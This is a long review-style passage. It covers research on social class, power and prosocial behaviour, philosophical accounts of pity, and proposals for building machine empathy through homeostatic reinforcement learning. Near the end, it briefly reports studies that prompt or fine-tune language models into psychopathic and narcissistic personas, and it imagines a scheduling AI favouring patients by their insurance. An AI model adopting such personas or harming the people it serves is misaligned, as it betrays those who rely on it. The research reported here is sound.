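The narrow confidence interval describes the average, not what a single study would find. In *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*, Wu and colleagues give a 90% prediction interval of −0.133 to 0.257, which estimates where the true correlation in a new study would usually fall. At the bottom of that range, 46% of the upper half by social class would be among the more helpful, and at the top, 58% would. Poorer people may therefore help more in some groups and situations, even though they help less on average.

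The association also depended on how researchers measured helping and on who received the help:

| Kind of helping | Correlation with class |
|---|---|
| Intentions to help | 0.039 |
| Actual helping | 0.079 |
| Helping that participants or others reported | 0.104 |
| Helping that researchers observed | 0.016 |
| Helping in public | 0.065 |
| Helping in private | 0.016 |
| Helping through organizations | 0.082 |
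| Helping strangers | 0.015 |

The correlations for observed helping and for helping strangers did not differ reliably from zero, so the overall result is less favourable to the rich than it first appears. People of higher class may exaggerate their good deeds. Reports by parents, teachers or colleagues gave a similar correlation to self-reports (0.063 against 0.075), which counts against this explanation, but they may also think too well of people with money and education.

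A second explanation is that studies of observed and reported helping mostly measure different behavior. Researchers often observe people dividing money with a stranger in a laboratory, while surveys ask about donations and volunteering. A lawyer who volunteers on a school board, for example, may still keep most of the money in a laboratory game. Income had a correlation of 0.086 with helping in daily life and 0.008 with helping in the laboratory.

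The difference between public and private helping is based on only 82 effect sizes, but other experiments are consistent with it. In two of them, lower-class participants dividing money with someone were more generous in private than in public, while higher-class participants were more generous in public. Higher-class participants also more often said that pride motivated them. If part of the association reflects a wish to be seen helping, that part does not show greater concern for the people helped.

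Wu and colleagues also checked whether selective publication had distorted the average. Unpublished studies, mostly dissertations, did not give reliably different results from published ones. Of the 1,106 effect sizes, 760 came from analyses that had no hypothesis about class, for example because the researchers had recorded income only as a background variable. Those researchers had little reason to hide an unwelcome result, and their results did not differ reliably from the rest.

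They also examined the 557 statistically significant results. If class were unrelated to helping in every study, about half of these results should have had *p* values below 0.025, but 87% did. Selective publication of chance results therefore can't explain the whole set, although this check ignores whether a result favours the rich or the poor.

The early psychological studies relied partly on students, which might explain why they found something different. Wu and colleagues found no significant association among students for any measure of class they could test. The correlation was −0.014 for income and 0.001 for students' ranking of themselves. Student samples may therefore be poorly suited to detecting the positive association, but the pooled results do not show that richer students are less helpful.

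### Helping face to face and helping with money

In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) argue that both theories are right, but about different situations. People of lower class see themselves as more connected to others, so they should be more willing to help someone they meet in person. People of higher class have more money, so they should be more willing to help when help is expensive. The two effects could cancel out when a person in need asks for money directly.

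They tested this first by reanalysing part of the data collected by Wu and colleagues. They kept only studies that compared people's objective class, such as income or education, with their actual behaviour, and recorded whether the helper dealt directly with the person in need. This left 245 studies with 679,721 participants. Without direct contact, the correlation between class and helping was 0.12 if helping cost money and 0.08 if it did not. With direct contact, it was 0.02 in both cases and not statistically significant.

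Direct contact clearly makes a difference, but the theory also predicts that people of lower class should help more when someone needs help in person and it costs no money. On average they did not. Stark and colleagues suggest that such situations are rare outside the laboratory because most help requires some sacrifice, such as time. That may be right, but the reanalysis then supports only the weaker claim that the tendency of the rich to help more nearly disappears when people meet. The evidence that money matters is also less firm. When Wu and colleagues compared help that required money or goods with help that did not, they found a reliable difference for occupational prestige but not for income or education.

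Stark and colleagues then looked for the reasons behind the two effects in 16,368 survey responses from 8,525 people in Germany. Richer people were more satisfied with their income, and people who were more satisfied donated more, which fits the economic explanation. The researchers used disagreement with the statement "How my life is going depends on me" as a measure of how connected people felt to others. People who disagreed more tended to be of lower class and to spend more hours caring for people who needed support.

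That statement is about control over one's life, and Stark and colleagues accept that it captures a feeling of dependence, not emotional closeness. The cause could also run the other way, since a woman who spends her evenings looking after a disabled brother may well feel that her life is not in her own hands. The effect was also tiny. A one-point increase in the class score, slightly more than a standard deviation, was associated with about 11 seconds less care per working day through this route.

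Finally, they ran an experiment with 958 online participants, who received either 50 cents or $2 and could share it with a partner who had nothing. In one version, the partner had to accept whatever the participant gave. In the other, the partner could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants shared an average of 36 cents in the first version and 52 cents in the second.

This shows that people give more to someone they depend on, but not that dependence makes them care more, because a participant who fears losing his own bonus has a selfish reason to make a decent offer. Participants with $2 gave away more money than those with 50 cents (68 cents against 20), but a smaller share of what they had (34% against 40%). Participants' real-life social class was unrelated to how much they shared.

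### Does inequality make the rich less generous?

In 2015 Stéphane Côté, Julian House and Robb Willer proposed another way to reconcile the findings. They argued that inequality makes rich people feel entitled to what they have and therefore less willing to share it. In a survey of 1,498 Americans that included a chance to give away something of real value, people with higher incomes were less generous than poorer people in the most unequal states but more generous in the least unequal ones. They then ran an experiment in which participants read that inequality in their home state was either high or low. Richer participants gave less than poorer ones only when they had read that it was high.

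In 2019, Schmukle, Korndörfer and Egloff looked for the same pattern in much larger samples. They examined donations by about 28,000 American households, the choices of about 1,300 Germans in an economic game, and volunteering among about 31,000 people in 30 countries. Inequality did not change the relation between income and generosity in any of these.

Similarly, across 230 effect sizes in *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*, the correlation between income and prosociality was practically the same in more and less equal countries. A rise of one standard deviation in a country's inequality changed the correlation by less than 0.001 (confidence interval −0.017 to 0.016). Inequality did not reliably change the results for education, occupation or subjective class either.

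The 2015 experiment changed what people believed about inequality where they lived, and these comparisons do not repeat it. A banker who works among millionaires may think a fairly equal country is very unequal, and national statistics would not show this. But the original claim was also about actual differences in inequality between American states, and a much larger set of American households did not show the pattern. Inequality is therefore unlikely to explain why studies of class disagree.

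People in general may still be less helpful where inequality is high. A separate meta-analysis of 100 studies found a small negative relation between inequality and prosocial behaviour (*r* = −0.064), although results varied widely. This relation applies to everyone living with inequality, so it does not show that the rich become less generous than the poor.

### What a gift reveals about empathy

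Suppose two people each give $50 to a food bank. One earns $20,000 a year and the other $200,000. If an extra dollar matters less the more money a person has, the same gift is a smaller sacrifice for the richer donor. Economists often assume that the value of income to a person rises with its logarithm, which makes the sacrifice in a small gift roughly proportional to the share of income given away. The $50 is 0.25% of the poorer donor's income and 0.025% of the richer donor's.

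Suppose people give when their concern for the recipient, multiplied by the benefit to the recipient, exceeds their own loss from giving. The poorer donor must then care ten times as much as the richer one to give the same $50. People who give the same amount could therefore differ greatly in how much they care, and a rich person who gives slightly more may still care less. For this reason, the small positive correlation that Wu and colleagues found cannot show whether wealth reduces empathy.

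Comparing the share of income people give is fairer than comparing amounts, but it still does not measure empathy reliably. A household that spends everything on rent and food may have nothing to spare, however much its members care, while a household with savings can give away 2% without changing how it lives. Comparing hours volunteered has a similar problem, because a consultant who pays for childcare can volunteer on a Saturday more easily than a shop worker whose shifts change every week.

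One field experiment in a Dutch city tried to make the sacrifice more similar for rich and poor. Researchers misdelivered envelopes to rich and poor households and recorded whether the residents passed them on. Some envelopes contained cash, which a poor household might badly need, while others contained a card for a bank transfer that only the intended recipient could use. The residents did not know they were being studied, so they had no reason to impress a researcher. Rich households returned more envelopes, and the researchers found no evidence that wealth made people less helpful. This is better evidence about behaviour than a survey of donations. But returning a letter requires little feeling for the addressee, and people under less strain may find it easier to remember to do it.

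How much people give also depends on who receives it. In *Class impressions* (2017), participants' own class had little or no relation to how prosocial they were, but they were less prosocial towards people of higher class. This pattern was most consistent with a concern for fairness, perhaps because someone who already has plenty seems to need less. A rich participant who assumes that a stranger is poorer may share money because the difference seems unfair, without imagining what the stranger's life is like.

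Helping others may make people more empathetic, whereas most studies assume that empathy leads people to help. *Helping People in Times of Need Cultivates Empathy Over Time* (2026) examines the idea that less wealthy people face more hardship, help others partly so that they can count on support later, and become more empathetic through helping. If so, a wealthy person who can pay for a removal van, a babysitter and a home nurse would have fewer occasions to learn what her neighbours are going through, even if she started out caring as much as they do.

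## Whether loss of vulnerability explains the effect

When a nurse becomes head of her department, she gains control over the other nurses' hours and promotions. She also earns more, has more freedom, sees less of her old colleagues and has less to fear from them. If she then cares less about a junior nurse's troubles, any of these changes could be the reason. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for such a decline, some of which would apply even if she were as easy to harm as before.

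### Four explanations

Fiske (1993), in *Controlling other people*, offered a theory of why powerful people stereotype others. People without power watch those who control what happens to them so they can predict and influence it. This attention gives them a detailed picture of the person, which may not match any stereotype. People with power pay less attention because they can get what they want without it, have too much else to attend to, or like to dominate and don't want to pay attention.

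Of the possible reasons powerful people pay less attention to subordinates, only the lack of need involves vulnerability. A department head with 60 nurses may overlook one of them for lack of time, and she would still lack time if her own job were in danger. Only some kinds of vulnerability are relevant, too. Fear of cancer gives her no reason to study a junior nurse's moods, but she would have a reason if inspectors were about to interview that nurse about how the head runs the department. If dependence directs attention, a boss should pay close attention to any subordinate whose cooperation she needs, however much power she has.

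Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) proposed a broader explanation in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. They argued that power brings rewards and freedom, which encourage people to go after what they want. People without power face threats, punishment and constraint, so they hold back and look out for danger. They also pay more attention to other people's interests, according to the paper.

On this theory, the new department head may notice less about others partly because fewer people can hurt her, but also because her job is full of new opportunities, a reason unrelated to her safety. The theory also implies that power makes people bolder when nobody else is involved, such as when they choose a route for a solo mountain walk.

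Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, agrees that power energizes people but argues that they mostly pursue goals rather than pleasures. They concentrate on whatever matters most to them at the time and neglect the rest. A department head preoccupied with her budget might walk past a crying nurse, but she might notice him at once if she were trying to stop nurses from resigning. This account explains both responses without a change in vulnerability, and it fits the finding that power made communal people act more responsibly.

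In *The social distance theory of power*, Magee and Smith (2013) argue that when two people depend on each other unequally, the one who depends less feels more distant, and that distance leads people to think more abstractly. Magee and Smith expect this to affect how powerful people infer and respond to others' mental states. For example, a department head may see a staffing shortfall when a nurse's friend would see that she hasn't slept for two nights.

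Distance theory resembles Fiske's, but the two can make different predictions. Suppose we could score dependence, and the department head's dependence on the nurse were 2 and the nurse's on her were 8. A new rule then requires each to approve the other's work, which raises the scores to 7 and 13. By Fiske's reasoning, the department head should now watch the nurse much more closely, because she depends on the nurse far more. But if distance depends on the gap between the scores, which is still 6, she should feel as distant from the nurse as before.

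Researchers do not always distinguish social distance from independence. *Not So Lonely at the Top* describes an earlier review by Lee and Tiedens as evidence that power creates social distance, and equates that distance with independence. If a study measures distance by asking people how independent they feel, it cannot show that distance matters in addition to dependence.

There is also some evidence that power makes people feel closer to others. Live Science's *Power Leads to Illusions of Closeness* reports a conference study in which people who felt powerful were less afraid of being judged because they felt more similar to the person judging them. The work is preliminary and began as an undergraduate project. Feeling similar to someone doesn't guarantee understanding them, either. A manager who assumes his staff share his ambitions may feel close to them and never ask what they want.

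Evolutionary psychology suggests an explanation based more on selfishness than on attention. Ancestors who used power to gain mates and feed their own children may have left more descendants. But anyone who announced this aim would have struggled to win support. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believed they would rule better than the current leaders, but who, once in charge, enjoyed power and felt they deserved a larger share. On this account, the tendency spread because people who had it left more descendants, without anyone consciously planning to do so.

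Vulnerability has little to do with this explanation. An opportunity to take more triggers the selfishness, and the leader's exposure to harm matters only if fear of revenge limits what he takes. The explanation predicts that people with sincere intentions will become more selfish without having foreseen it and will favour their partners and children. It does not predict that they will understand others less well, since a leader who can read people is better at exploiting them.

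The evolutionary story has several weaknesses. Many hunter-gatherer bands kept any one man from rising far above the rest, so our ancestors may have had few chances to abuse power. Guinote cites a review of ethnographic accounts in which small hunting and gathering societies developed power structures to keep the peace and organize religious rituals. If so, evolution could have favoured leaders who served their group. A revolutionary who becomes a tyrant may have held ruthless ideals from the start. Power also helps with almost any goal, so a general desire for it needs no special evolutionary explanation, although enjoying power over other people might.

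| Explanation | What changes with power | Prediction that sets it apart | Role of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (Fiske) | Less need to watch others, less time or less wish to | Bosses attend closely to subordinates they depend on | Important, but only as dependence on a particular person |
| Approach and inhibition (Keltner and colleagues) | More rewards and fewer threats | Power makes people bolder even when they are alone | Part of the cause, along with rewards |
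| Social distance (Magee and Smith) | Less dependence on others than they have on oneself | Raising both sides' dependence equally leaves the gap in distance unchanged | Matters only relative to the other person's dependence |
| Evolved selfishness | More opportunity to take a larger share | Sincere people become selfish without foreseeing it | Small, through fear of revenge |

A loss of general vulnerability, such as a lower risk of illness or bereavement, is not the main cause in any of these explanations. So if powerful people become less concerned about others, that would not show that people stop caring once they become harder to harm.

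### Control without a change in dependence

Goodwin, Gubin and colleagues, in *Power Can Bias Impression Processes*, distinguish two ways in which powerful people stereotype others. They may overlook information that contradicts a stereotype, because they do not depend on the person they are judging. They may also actively look for information that fits the stereotype, because they control what happens to that person.

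In one study, participants assessed internship applicants. The researchers varied how much control participants had over the outcome, but not how much they depended on the applicants. Participants with more control paid more attention to the applicants' stereotypic attributes. Control can therefore change what people attend to without making them less dependent.

This result is evidence that dependence is not the whole explanation, but it does not show that control reduces concern. A recruiter may use a stereotype as a shortcut and still want the applicant to do well. The control group can also be a problem in such experiments. In a similar one that Guinote describes, the researchers told the powerful group that their judgments would have a 30% impact on the final decision and the control group that theirs would have none. People whose judgments have no effect have little reason to read an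 application carefully, so the two groups may differ in effort as well as power.

Overbeck and Park (2001) note that the research most relevant to theirs usually created power by letting one person's decisions determine what happened to another. This method suits studies of how control affects people, but it is less useful for studying the effects of safety, because a participant who decides whether a stranger gets an internship is no safer than before.

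Earlier results do not settle the question either. Snodgrass found that subordinates knew better what bosses thought of them, as Fiske's theory predicts. But Schmid Mast and colleagues found that people with high power judged others more accurately than people with low power, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Van Kleef and colleagues had pairs of students talk about suffering. Neither student controlled anything the other needed, so dependence on the partner cannot directly explain why listeners with a higher sense of power responded less. These listeners also had less desire to get to know their partner, which fits the distance theory better.

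### Powerful people who could lose their position

To find out whether vulnerability matters, researchers would have to keep people's power the same, vary how easily they could be harmed, and measure their concern for someone else. No known experiment does all of this.

One difficulty is that power and dependence are connected by definition. If a subordinate gains the ability to cut her boss's pay, the boss becomes more vulnerable but also loses some power over her. Researchers could avoid this by using a danger that the subordinate does not control. For example, they could adapt the ticket experiment by Khademi and colleagues, telling half the allocators that a random draw might cancel their pay and guaranteeing the pay of the rest. Every allocator would then listen to a receiver describe a recent loss. If general vulnerability supports concern, the allocators whose pay is at risk should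 show more of it. If only dependence on a particular person matters, the two groups should respond alike.

The closest research compares stable hierarchies with unstable ones. In six studies, people of low rank showed a cardiovascular pattern associated with threat when the ranks were stable. When the ranks could change, people of high rank showed that pattern, while people of low rank showed one associated with rising to a challenge. However, these cardiovascular patterns don't show whether someone is concerned about other people.

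*Analysis of the Reverse Impact upon Power Effect* applies a similar idea to behaviour. Its two experiments tested the hypothesis that unstable power makes powerful people more inhibited and powerless people readier to act, especially if they strongly want power. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to be a "distributor" or a "recipient" in a gambling task, and varied how stable their power was. Varying stability comes close to changing vulnerability separately from power, but inhibition need not reflect concern for the recipient, because a distributor who may soon swap places with the recipient has a selfish reason to hold back.

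Insecurity can also make powerful people harsher. Tobore cites research in which powerholders who perceived a threat became confrontational towards subordinates and submissive towards superiors. In other work he cites, powerful people who felt incompetent became aggressive. He also suggests that leaders may cling to power because they fear retaliation for what they have done. A department head who fears for her job may pay close attention to her nurses to find out who has been complaining.

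The kind of danger people face, and who controls it, may affect their empathy more than the size of the danger does. If a hospital may close, a department head and a junior nurse face the same loss, and the department head's own worry may help her understand the nurse's. If the nurse wants the department head's job, the department head has a reason to wish her ill. The department head is vulnerable in both situations, but only the threat of closure gives the two women a common interest.

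### Aristotle and Rousseau on who feels pity

Philosophers linked concern for others to shared risk long before psychologists ran experiments on power. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines pity as pain at the sight of a destructive or painful evil that befalls someone who does not deserve it. The evil must also be one that the observer might expect to befall himself or a friend soon.

Aristotle infers that a person can feel pity only if he believes that such an evil could happen to him or a friend. People who are completely ruined do not feel it, because they think nothing worse can happen to them. Nor do people who imagine themselves immensely fortunate, because they think they have every good thing, including safety from evil. He adds that people in a panic do not feel pity either, because they are absorbed in their own troubles.

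Aristotle's argument is about how vulnerable people believe they are, which can differ from how vulnerable they actually are. A young king's belief that he is invincible can keep him from pitying anyone, even if he dies of a fever the next week. If Aristotle is right, writing about past power could reduce pity by making the writer feel secure, even if he is no safer.

The argument also does not imply that more vulnerability always produces more pity. Suppose pity averages 3 out of 10 among ruined people, 6 among fairly secure people who know they could lose what they have, and 3 among people who feel untouchable. A study that compared only the two extremes, as many power experiments do, would find no difference and miss the effect of security.

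The words "or a friend" in Aristotle's definition of pity raise a deeper problem for basing concern on vulnerability. They mean that a person who is safe himself can still feel pity if a friend could suffer the same evil. But the friend's danger frightens him only if he already cares about the friend. In such cases, concern for one person helps to explain pity for another, but the argument does not explain the original concern.

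Rousseau, in *Emile, or On Education* (1762), applies a similar argument to social rank. Kings have no pity for their people, he writes, "because they never expect to be ordinary men." He says the rich are hard on the poor because they do not fear poverty, and nobles look down on commoners because they will never be commoners themselves. He also claims that the Turks were kinder and more hospitable than his own countrymen because no rich man could count on staying rich under their arbitrary government.

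Rousseau's comparison with the Turks is close to the experiment that psychologists have not run, since it holds wealth roughly constant and varies how secure that wealth is. But it rests on his impression of two countries that also differed in religion and customs, both of which could affect how people treat a beggar or a guest.

Rousseau's explanation also depends on how closely someone's misfortune must resemble one the observer could suffer. A king will probably never starve because the harvest failed, but he can fall ill or lose a child. If pity requires only that the observer can suffer in some way, kings meet that condition like everyone else, and Rousseau has not explained why they lack pity. If it requires that the observer could suffer the same misfortune for the same reason, the explanation works for kings but rules out many ordinary cases of concern. For example, a man could not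 feel compassion for a woman with complications in childbirth unless he had a wife or friend who might face them.

### Nussbaum and the compassionate god

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum examines this argument in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001). She analyses compassion as the judgments that another person's suffering is serious and undeserved, and that the person's wellbeing matters as part of one's own goals. She thinks the further judgment that one could suffer in a similar way, which she calls the judgment of similar possibilities, helps people see why someone else's suffering matters but is not strictly necessary for compassion.

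She still considers this aid very important for human beings, and often indispensable in practice, because people have limited imaginations and easily treat the suffering of strangers as remote from their own lives. A landowner who thinks about how he too could go hungry may begin to see his tenants' hunger as something that matters, rather than a fact about the estate.

Nussbaum uses the example of a compassionate god to show that the judgment is not necessary in principle. An all-knowing god would understand how bad human suffering is without having anything to fear. A loving god would already care about human beings, so it would not need to imagine being one of them.

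The example shows that the idea of an invulnerable being that feels compassion is not contradictory. But the example starts with a god who already loves people and understands them perfectly, so it cannot show what would cause a being that had never been at risk to care about anyone, or whether a person who gradually became safer would go on caring.

### Concern for dangers one does not share

Caring for infants is a more ordinary test of this explanation. A nurse on a ward for premature babies watches in case a baby stops breathing because its brain is too immature to keep the rhythm going. No adult can become a premature baby, and the nurse may have no children or friends with babies, but she can still be deeply concerned about the baby.

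Someone who thinks that vulnerability is necessary could reply that the nurse can also suffer and die. But so can a king, so anyone who gives this reply must abandon Rousseau's explanation of why kings lack pity. They could also say that the nurse is vulnerable because she would grieve if the baby died. But she would grieve because she cares about the baby, so her grief cannot explain why she cares. The fact that she was once a newborn does not help either, since Aristotle's argument concerns evils that a person might still expect.

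Infant care also shows that great power can go together with great concern. An adult controls almost everything a baby needs, while the baby controls very little that the adult needs. Yet most parents don't feel especially distant from their newborns, so unequal dependence doesn't always make people feel distant. This may be because humans evolved to respond to helpless infants, or because knowing that someone depends on them makes people feel responsible, as Tost and Johnson argue about managers. Some parents do neglect or abuse their children, so such power doesn't guarantee concern.

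These examples refute the claim that concern requires exposure to the same danger. They do not show that concern could exist without any vulnerability, and no human case could, because everyone, including people who look after babies, can be hurt, fall ill and die.

### Acquiring, keeping and informing concern

The claim that concern depends on vulnerability can mean that people need to be vulnerable to acquire concern, to keep it, or to understand what others are suffering. These three claims are independent and need different evidence.

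Rousseau's kings mainly illustrate the claim about acquiring concern. A hereditary king grows up expecting never to be an ordinary man, so he may never have learned to care about ordinary people. Rousseau therefore wants Emile's tutor to teach him early that the misfortunes of others could one day be his own. People may also acquire concern through hardship, if facing it leads them to help each other and helping makes them more empathetic. It is difficult to test whether vulnerability is necessary for acquiring concern, because everyone begins life as a helpless infant. Researchers can compare people who faced more hardship with people who faced less, but they have no comparison group that was never vulnerable.

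Experiments on power mainly test whether a change in power weakens concern for others in adults who have already learned to care. But they rarely measure whether participants feel less vulnerable. A better test would follow people whose exposure to harm fell sharply while their authority stayed the same, such as junior employees who inherited enough money never to need a wage. If they became less concerned about colleagues who feared redundancy, that would support the claim that people need to be vulnerable to keep their concern for others. Researchers would still need to rule out simpler causes, such as spending less time at work.

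Concern could also outlast the vulnerability that produced it. A woman who grew up hungry may still give to food banks after being rich for 40 years. Her early hunger would explain how she acquired the concern, and habit or moral conviction might explain why she kept it. Another woman with the same childhood might stop giving once hunger no longer seemed real to her. We cannot infer which woman is more typical from the fact that hardship taught both to care.

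The distinction affects how to build machines that care about people. If vulnerability is needed only to acquire concern, a machine might need it only during training, but if concern fades without vulnerability, the machine would have to stay vulnerable for as long as people relied on its concern.

Someone can care a great deal about others and still misunderstand what they suffer. A surgeon who has never had an operation may want to spare her patients distress but not realize how frightening it is to wait for hours without news. If she later becomes a patient herself, she may start sending someone out to talk to the people waiting. This change can come from learning more about what they need, even if she cares no more than before.

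But the surgeon could also learn what her patients experience by asking them, reading their complaints or spending a morning in the waiting room, and these sources might tell her more than her own operation would. Personal experience can also mislead. A surgeon who was bored while she waited for her own operation may assume that boredom is her patients' main problem too.

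## How a machine's concern can be built on its own vulnerability

Researchers cannot find people who were never vulnerable, but they can add vulnerability and concern for others to machines separately. A group of neuroscientists around Antonio Damasio at the University of Southern California has proposed building machines that must protect their own condition, then making them register harm to others as harm to themselves. In simulations of this idea, agents with their own needs let a partner starve unless the designers also made them treat the partner's need as their own.

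### Giving a machine something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A chess program plays to win because its programmers chose that goal, and it would play the same moves if its computer were about to overheat. Living things have a goal of their own, staying alive, which they pursue through homeostasis, the process of keeping body states such as temperature within survivable limits. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well homeostasis is going. They suggest that a machine with a similar process might acquire an equivalent of feelings, and so a reason to care about what it does.

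Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes researchers who think a robot has no need for feelings as long as people keep it charged and repaired. In their view, it would need them only if it could be damaged and could respond to the damage. They therefore favour soft materials with embedded sensors, which would let a robot detect a cut in its skin and repair it before the damage went deeper. Deep learning, which trains many-layered networks to find patterns in data, could help the robot connect external events with internal changes, such as a sharp edge with a cut.

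A robot that protects itself might also harm people who get in its way. To address this, Man and Damasio propose two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. If a robot already has genuine feelings, they argue, "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" would make it behave ethically. Designers have to build in this link, because being vulnerable does not create it.

### The comparison with sociopaths

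In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, developed the proposal. They argued that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it focuses on recognizing emotions and performing suitable responses, and neglects feeling. In their view, preventing this requires AI that is artificially vulnerable and fully empathic.

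In a January 2026 article for USC, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable explained why AI is compared to sociopaths. Sociopaths feel little concern for others' pain but learn by reasoning how to react to it, and this does little to stop them from doing harm. A chatbot that has learned to sound sympathetic may be no safer. Damasio says in the article that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself."

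As the comparison shows, someone can understand people without caring about them, like the boys with psychopathic tendencies whom Jones and colleagues studied. But a callous person harms others to get something he wants, such as money, while a machine without needs wants nothing for itself. Crable imagines a surgery-scheduling program that starts to favour patients whose insurance pays more, but it could do this just because someone had told it to raise revenue. Giving it needs of its own would add a self-interest that could conflict with the patients' interests, and the designers would then have to rely on empathy to control that self-interest.

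Human sociopaths also count against the idea that vulnerability is enough for concern about others. They can be injured, go to prison and die, and Crable notes that they fear consequences for themselves.

The USC article describes a simpler version of the proposal, for which Damasio has received a US patent. Programmers would give an AI internal variables that represent its "integrity" or "health" and make it try to keep them in balance. Undesired actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. But if the designers decide which actions upset the balance, a lie could lower the machine's "health" without damaging the machine. The drop in "health" would then simply be a penalty for lying, whereas a robot that runs down its battery becomes less able to act.

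Roshni Lulla and Jonas Kaplan at USC are studying existing language models. Lulla found it easy to prompt models into psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic personas, while strongly prosocial prompts left them "kind of neutral". *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to narrow fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific set of examples. These studies suggest that a model's sympathetic manner is easy to disrupt, but they do not test whether vulnerability would make it more stable.

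### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward. The designers usually attach the reward to an outcome in the world, such as winning a game. Homeostatic reinforcement learning attaches it to the agent's internal state instead. The agent has a set point, such as an ideal energy level, and a number called its drive, *D*, which grows as its state moves away from the set point. The reward is the amount by which the drive falls from one time step to the next:

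r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here *t* is the current step and β is a constant that sets the scale of the rewards.

Suppose the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, and β is 100. A meal adds 0.1 to the agent's energy, and each step uses 0.003. If a hungry agent at −0.5 eats, its energy rises to −0.403 and its drive falls from 0.25 to about 0.162, which gives a reward of 8.8. The same meal gives a reward of only 1.0 to an agent at −0.1, and a penalty of 0.9 to an agent at the set point, because it raises that agent's energy above the set point. Since the reward depends on the agent's energy level, the designers don't have to specify when it should eat.

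To make a partner's need count as the agent's own, the designers add the partner's drive to the agent's, multiplied by a weight *w*:

D = D_self + w·D_partner

In the experiments below, *w* is 0.5, so a partner's hunger counts half as much as the agent's own. Suppose the agent has one meal and is at −0.1, while its partner, next to it, is at −0.5. The immediate reward is 0.8 for eating and 4.3 for passing the food. Without the added term, it would be 1.0 for eating and slightly below zero for passing. If both were at −0.5, even the coupled agent would get more from eating (8.6 against 4.1).

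### Three worlds in which agents could share food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, used these formulas to test when agents learn to help. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, reported the experiments again and added one in which agents had to work out their partner's state. Both papers compare four conditions:

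| Condition | Agent observes its partner's state | Partner's drive adds to the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

The simplest world imitates an experiment by the primatologist Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. An agent called the Possessor has food, and its Partner can only wait. Each has either high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. At every step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes food to the Partner, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

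A Possessor with no coupling always does best by eating, because passing food risks leaving it low on energy. In this world the drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so with a coupling weight of 0.5, a hungry Partner adds about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive. Passing food removes that 1.5 but carries a 10% risk of adding 2.9, an expected increase of about 0.3.

Yoshida and Man trained 20 agents in each condition. Those in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and their episodes stayed short. Agents with coupling kept both parties alive much longer. In the affective condition, the Possessor could not see when its Partner was hungry and learned to pass food very often. In the full condition, it passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low.

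The second world is a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. The Possessor has to carry food to the Partner and hand it over. Energy is now continuous, with the values from the worked example. The episode ends if either agent's level leaves the range from −1 to 1. One meal covers 33 steps of energy use and a round trip takes about ten, so a single Possessor can easily feed both. Again, it learned to do so only with coupling.

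In the third simulated world, both agents move around a two-dimensional field, and either can collect food, eat it or pass it on. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until its partner feeds it. Accidents also immobilize agents, with a probability of 0.05% per step. In the affective condition, Yoshida and Man recorded one agent fetching food for a partner that had run out of energy, which allowed the partner to move again. Agents in the none and cognitive conditions did not learn to help.

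### What the failures to help show

All the agents that failed to help had the same needs as those that helped. They could run out of energy, and in the cognitive condition they could also see that their partner was starving. In these worlds, coupling produced helping, but vulnerability did not, even when the agent knew its partner was in need.

In the food-sharing world, giving food away never increases an uncoupled Possessor's reward, so more training could not have changed the result. The same is largely true of the row of five positions. The Partner's death ends the episode for both agents there, but a well-fed Possessor loses almost nothing, because its reward comes from reducing its drive and it has little drive left to reduce.

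The two-dimensional field is a better test because each agent will probably need rescuing eventually. Both agents also ran the same network, so an agent whose network learned to rescue others would have been rescued in turn. The agents could in principle have learned to keep each other alive out of self-interest.

But these agents were very short-sighted. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1%, so a benefit 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one. An agent had an accident only once in 2,000 steps on average, so saving a partner who might return the favour was worth very little to it. The experiment shows that vulnerable agents do not automatically help each other, but agents that planned further ahead might learn to for selfish reasons.

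### Learning to read a partner's state

In the experiments so far, each agent received its partner's exact energy level as input. Animals have to infer another's hunger from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent a stand-in for a facial expression. A small network with random, fixed connections converted the agent's energy level into five numbers that its partner could see. Both agents had the same network, just as members of a species tend to show fear or pain in similar ways.

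The Possessor then trained a second network, the self-decoder, to work back from a display to the energy level that produced it. It had access to its own energy level and display, so it could use them to train the decoder, reducing the average squared difference between the decoded level and the true one. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's display and used the estimate of the Partner's energy to calculate the Partner's drive.

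For the row of five positions, Yoshida and Man counted the steps until either agent's energy left the permitted range. The table gives the averages and 95% confidence intervals over 20 runs with a trained decoder. "Raw display" means the agent observed the five numbers, and "decoded state" means it observed the estimated energy level.

| Condition | Steps survived |
|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw display | 356 ± 29 |
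| Cognitive, decoded state | 342 ± 36 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 |
| Full, raw display | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Full, decoded state | 2,812 ± 368 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last about 334 steps, so the cognitive agents seem to have given it almost nothing. With coupling, the pair survived at least six times as long. The intervals for the affective and full conditions overlap, so it is less certain that adding observation of the Partner to coupling improved survival. Agents with an untrained decoder also survived longer when coupled, though not as long as those with a trained one.

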